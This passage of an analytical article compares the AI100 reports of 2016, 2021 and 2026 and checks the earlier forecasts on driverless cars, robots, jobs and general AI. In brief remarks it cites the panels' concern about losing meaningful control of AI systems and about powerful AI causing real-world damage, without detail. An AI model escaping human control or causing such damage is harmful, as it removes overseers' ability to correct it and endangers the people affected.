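Two more questions came out of the workshops, one about predictions in high-stakes public decisions and one about AI in care. The committee also asked the panel to reflect on the first report, and Shah led a group that annotated it passage by passage. These notes make the differences between the two reports easy to see.

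| | 2016 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A typical North American city in 2030 | Societies worldwide, mostly in 2021 |
| Organization | Eight areas of life | 12 standing questions and two workshop questions |
| Military uses | Left out | A case study in the answer about governments |
| Bias | A concern that developers could address through careful design and use | A social problem that technical fixes can only partly solve |
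| Regulation | More emphasis on removing obstacles | More emphasis on oversight and restrictions |

### What the 2021 panel found on risk

AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) is mostly about harm that was already happening. One of the main dangers it describes is "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI can solve any problem when it is only a tool. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruiting program in 2018 because the program had learned from past hiring data to favor men. An audit of another hiring tool found that it associated success at work most strongly with being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

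The panel also warned about courts and police treating probabilities as facts. Researchers who tested the crime-prediction software PredPol on one US city found that it directed disproportionate attention to areas with more non-white and low-income residents. In medicine, a program for choosing patients who needed extra care ignored race but used future cost as a measure of illness. Hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on others with the same medical needs, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The panel's other major concern was disinformation, including fake videos and automated accounts that create a false impression of public agreement.

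The panel was less worried about AI's present effect on jobs. It found that AI had not yet had large effects on the overall economy and had contributed very little to rising inequality, but that this could change if governments reacted too slowly.

The panel discussed loss of control only briefly. It wrote that losing "meaningful control" of AI systems became more concerning as their abilities grew and society relied on them more. It partly answered Russell's criticism by mentioning research on systems that depend less on fixed, easily misstated objectives and citing a progress report from his center. Shah's group, however, did not annotate the sentence about superhuman robots.

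The second panel agreed with the first that no fully general AI existed, but it treated generality as a research subject with measurable progress. It described systems that learn from text without human labels, systems that learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones, and systems that apply old skills to new situations. The panel singled out transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, as a promising route to more general AI. It still expected AI to remain far from human abilities unless researchers connected it more closely to the physical world.

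The annotations contain some direct criticism of the 2016 report. Shah's group thought that several passages could be read as techno-solutionism, and attached this comment to the forecast that parking problems would disappear. It also questioned the first panel's emphasis on winning the public's trust, arguing that developers should involve the people a system will affect while designing it, rather than try to persuade them afterward. The first panel had argued that programs are easier to audit than people. The annotators replied that people can at least be asked for their reasons, whereas many systems trained on data seem to have no meaningful justification for their decisions.

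They still called the first panel's three policy recommendations "great suggestions", and thought both panels agreed that informed regulation was good and uninformed regulation bad. They also reported that research on collaboration between people and AI, Grosz's field, had produced fewer "flashy successes" than other areas, in part because "people are complicated". Grosz had made much the same point to AI researchers in 2015.

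Early responses to the 2021 report came partly from people close to the project. *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an announcement from Stanford HAI, which hosts AI100, emphasized how far AI had moved out of the laboratory. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) outlined the panel's answers. The French publication ActuIA reported Etzioni's praise for the range of experts involved and the report's measured tone. Etzioni had served on the 2016 panel and had argued publicly against alarm about superintelligence, so he was likely to welcome a report that focused mostly on present harms.

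## The 2026 report and the first report's forecasts ten years on

AI100 published its third report, "AI Goes Mainstream", on November 10, 2026. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. They became familiar to the public through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, 14 months after AI100's second report. Most of their progress has come from scaling, in which developers use ever more computing power, or "compute", to train systems on ever more data.

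Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, chairs the Standing Committee that commissioned the report. According to AI100, the committee now includes people from sociology, ethics and economics as well as computer science. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the Study Panel and was the first panel chair to work outside the United States. He studies systems of many interacting programs, a subject close to Grosz's own research.

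The panel had 12 members, five fewer than each earlier panel. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) names three of them: Sara Hooker, Toby Walsh and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell, the critic of the first report. AIhub also lists Walsh among the 2021 authors. Three more members, Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan, work in Germany (Winter, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*). At least five of the 12 worked outside the United States, compared with five of 17 in 2021 and three of 17 in 2016.

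The panel answered the same 12 standing questions as its predecessor, which gave AI100 two sets of answers to compare. It also added two "deep dives", one on scaling and one on geopolitics.

### The panel's findings

The panel credited scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but thought scaling was running into limits because developers are short of new, high-quality data and the compute for the most advanced models costs too much. It expected the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and "inference-time compute", giving a trained model more time to work through a problem before it answers. The headline of Constantin's article, "Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road", is stronger than the panel's conclusion. Extra reasoning time also uses compute, and the panel said the next five years should be as surprising as the last five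 if the current pace continued.

The panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way." It found that investment in data centers and chips had surpassed that of earlier booms and was straining supplies of energy and fresh water. The chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15 percent of US stock market gains in 2025. Yet the panel could not see AI's economic impact in national statistics or in companies' returns.

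Figures from the AI Index, the yearly data collection that began within AI100, complicate this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI companies' revenue was growing historically fast, but spending on compute and infrastructure was also at record levels. The report also estimated that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, so much of this value would not appear in company accounts. The panel may be right about returns to investors even if users are already benefiting considerably.

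The panel also found that a few US and Chinese organizations dominate the development of the most advanced AI. It reported international concern about who will own and have access to these systems. In its chapter on technical performance, the AI Index found that the gap between the best US and Chinese models had almost closed. Closer competition between the two countries does little for the rest of the world if both keep control of their systems.

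*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions, several of which concern harm. In the panel's view, military AI had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". The 2016 panel had left out military uses, and the 2021 panel had covered them in a case study. Cybersecurity had become a major risk, both because people could use AI for attacks and because powerful AI systems might themselves cause real-world damage. The panel noted that AI systems had already found serious security flaws in code. It also thought AI-generated media had ended a century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence.

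The 2026 report concludes that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging," a marked change from the first report. In 2016 Stone had described a conscious decision to give no credence to the idea of machines surpassing and threatening people. In 2018 Grosz and Stone had used the phrase "science fiction" for general-purpose AI itself rather than its risks. The new panel said that older ethical concerns needed "ever more attention" alongside these risks.

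The panel found that AI was changing billions of lives while the public had little say in how companies developed and used it. Governments had not made up for this. They increasingly treated AI as a matter of national security, and there was little international agreement on how to govern it. Constantin noted as an exception that US voters had rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures a week before the report came out. Such votes give people a say over data centers near their homes, but hardly any over what the AI systems in them do.

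### First reactions

The *Financial Times* took up the question of public influence on November 18 in an article called "The Dangers of AI 'Handoverism'", a word that suggests a readiness to hand decisions over to machines. According to the summary of the article in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the report's authors argue that using AI is a collective choice, not a technological inevitability, and that society has to stay "in the loop". *Society-in-the-Loop*, a 2018 paper by Rahwan, made a similar argument. Engineers often speak of keeping a human in the loop, a person who supervises a system. Rahwan argued that a single supervisor cannot settle conflicts between groups with different interests, so the public needs a way to negotiate them.

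Rahwan, who directs a research center on humans and machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also discussed the report in *AI has become a major force shaping our world*, an interview with his own research society, the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft. According to the introduction to hpd's German reprint, *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“*, he thought Europe had to make use of a "Sputnik moment" and remained optimistic that AI would speed up scientific discovery. The phrase refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which shocked the United States into spending more on science.

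As in 2021, many of the early responses came from institutions with a stake in the report. Stanford HAI runs the study, and the Max Planck Society and the Lamarr Institute, which published Winter's article, each had a researcher on the panel. Coverage in the *Financial Times* and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, is more independent evidence of interest, but it does not show that anyone has acted on the findings.

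### What the 2021 panel missed

When the interviewer asked which development had surprised the panel most, Rahwan said he thought the 2021 report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had not predicted ChatGPT.

The second panel had named transformers, the networks behind modern language models, as a promising route to more general AI, but it underestimated how far developers could get by making them bigger. It expected AI to remain far from human abilities without a closer connection to the physical world. Finale Doshi-Velez, a Harvard computer scientist on that panel, said in Harvard SEAS's *Present and future of AI* that AI had recently become much better at "specific types of tasks" where there was plenty of data. She did not anticipate that the effect of large amounts of data would carry over from one task to many.

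At the end of a Stanford talk on November 18 moderated by Russ Altman, AI100's original faculty director, Wooldridge asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go, and what this implied for forecasting. The question is awkward for AI100, which had presented its reliance on insiders as an advantage. In the introduction to the 2021 report, AI100 called the study unique partly because its authors were "firmly rooted within the field" and had worked in it for many years.

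The panel defends its predecessors mainly by arguing that few people predicted where AI would be by 2026. That is fair, but it does not explain the mistake. A likely reason, inferred from their reports, is that the earlier panel members' expertise came from years of building a separate system for each problem, which gave them good grounds to expect the next problem to take years as well. That experience became a poor guide once scaling allowed one expensive training run to produce a system that could do many things its developers had not built it to do.

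The reforms that followed the first report could not have prevented this. Grosz and her colleagues had set out to bring in more disciplines and regions, which helped the second panel see how AI was affecting people, but sociologists and philosophers had no particular reason to predict the effects of scaling better than computer scientists did. The standing questions were more useful here because the second panel had to write down its expectations about general AI, which the third could then check.

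The same caution applies to the 2026 panel's view that scaling is running into limits, because it too is a judgment by insiders about how far a method can go.

### Testing the forecasts of 2016

The first report's forecasts extend to 2030, but ten years is long enough to judge four of them: that driverless transport would soon be common, that home robots would stay limited to narrow jobs, that AI would replace tasks more than jobs, and that progress would come through specialized systems.

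The forecast about driverless transport was wrong on timing. The panel had cited a prediction of wide adoption by 2020, but in that year only a few people could hail a car with no driver. In April 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that Waymo, which grew out of the Google cars the panel had described in 2016, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Waymo then served only a handful of US cities, whereas the panel had been writing about a typical North American city. It is not yet clear whether driverless cars will be commonplace by 2030, or whether city residents will own fewer cars and live farther from work, as the panel also predicted.

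The more cautious forecast about home robots has held so far, though investors have become more hopeful. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual review, lists "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, among the year's main themes. On its page of past predictions, State of AI Report, the same publisher says its worst recent miss was expecting investment in humanoid robots to fade because the robots lacked a proven market. But investment reflects what people hope robots will do, and the products lag behind those hopes. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. A household robot that can do most chores unaided could still arrive before 2030.

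The evidence on work is mixed. The 2016 panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term. MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) summarizes the Index as finding that workforce disruption has "moved from prediction to reality" and is affecting young workers first. But the 2026 AI100 panel found no clear effect of AI in national economic data, and Stanford HAI describes the evidence about work as "contested".

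These findings may be compatible. If AI takes over the routine tasks that employers used to give to beginners, a company can keep its experienced staff and hire fewer new people. No one's job then disappears in the way the 2016 panel imagined, but some young people cannot find work. The distinction between tasks and jobs is then less helpful than it seemed in 2016, and it is still unclear whether the forecast was right.

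The first panel named taxi and truck driving as whole jobs that AI was likely to take over. The 2026 panel instead reported that AI was already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, and noted that people had believed all three were beyond its reach.

The fourth claim, about specialized systems, was the first report's central argument. It accurately described AI in 2016 but has failed as a forecast. By 2026, Wooldridge said in a statement quoted by Constantin, powerful general-purpose tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". In its AI Index, Stanford HAI found that AI models improved rapidly during 2025 in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, and did better in tests of tax, legal reasoning and corporate finance. They improved so quickly that it was hard for the tests to keep up.

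Stone had dismissed the idea of a single intelligence that could improve any application. Software companies now come close to it by adding the same language model to a word processor, a search engine and a customer service line. His example of the car and the laundry has held up better. Work on driverless cars still has not produced a robot that can fold most people's laundry, and the cars themselves needed many years of separate engineering.

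The first panel's forecasts were therefore more accurate for machines that have to move through the physical world than for work that people do with words, code and symbols, where a general-purpose system needs no new hardware and can spread as soon as it is good enough. The panel's main mistake about physical machines was to expect self-driving cars too soon. Specialized AI has not disappeared. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which the 2026 panel cited as recognition of AI's importance to science, went partly to the developers of AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins.

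Grosz's view of this reversal is unclear. Neither Smith's summary of the 2026 report nor Stanford HAI's notice of Wooldridge's talk mentions her. Her 2018 remark with Stone about science fiction described the technology of the time, so it does not show what she thinks now.

### Is five years too long?

The panel ended its conclusions by warning that "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." The warning soon came true. On November 20, ten days after publication, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every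 step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

The proof supports the panel's finding that AI was transforming mathematics. But any account of AI's achievements in mathematics that the panel had finished by early November would not include this proof, the most famous of them.

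ChatGPT exposed a more serious weakness. It came out a little over a year after the second report, and AI100 did not publish another full assessment for four years. During that time, governments, schools and employers had to decide how to respond to generative AI, but the latest AI100 report was written before most of them had heard of it.

Yearly publications are better suited to that job. In the introduction to the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI wrote that the Index had documented AI's arrival "as a mainstream force" a year earlier. AI100's third report made the same point in its title more than a year after the Index did.

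A yearly schedule has its own drawbacks, as the State of AI Report shows. Each year its publisher makes forecasts for the next twelve months and then grades them, which is a stricter test than AI100 has set itself. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this as a miss in 2024, but the prediction later came true. The publisher accepts that "a one-year clock punishes calls that are early". Reviewing forecasts after five or ten years can show whether they were wrong or only early. The 2016 forecast about driverless cars, for example, looked plainly wrong in 2020 but now looks more like an early one.

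When the second report came out, Stone told Stanford HAI that it was a "wonderful template" because future panels could reconsider its questions every five years. The third panel's review of its predecessor supports that view. Five years is a reasonable time in which to learn which expectations were mistaken and why, but it is too long for people who need advice on a technology that can change within weeks. The Standing Committee funded the two workshops of 2019 between reports, and it could also ask panel members for a short yearly update to the few standing questions whose answers change fastest, such as those on recent advances, general AI and pressing dangers.
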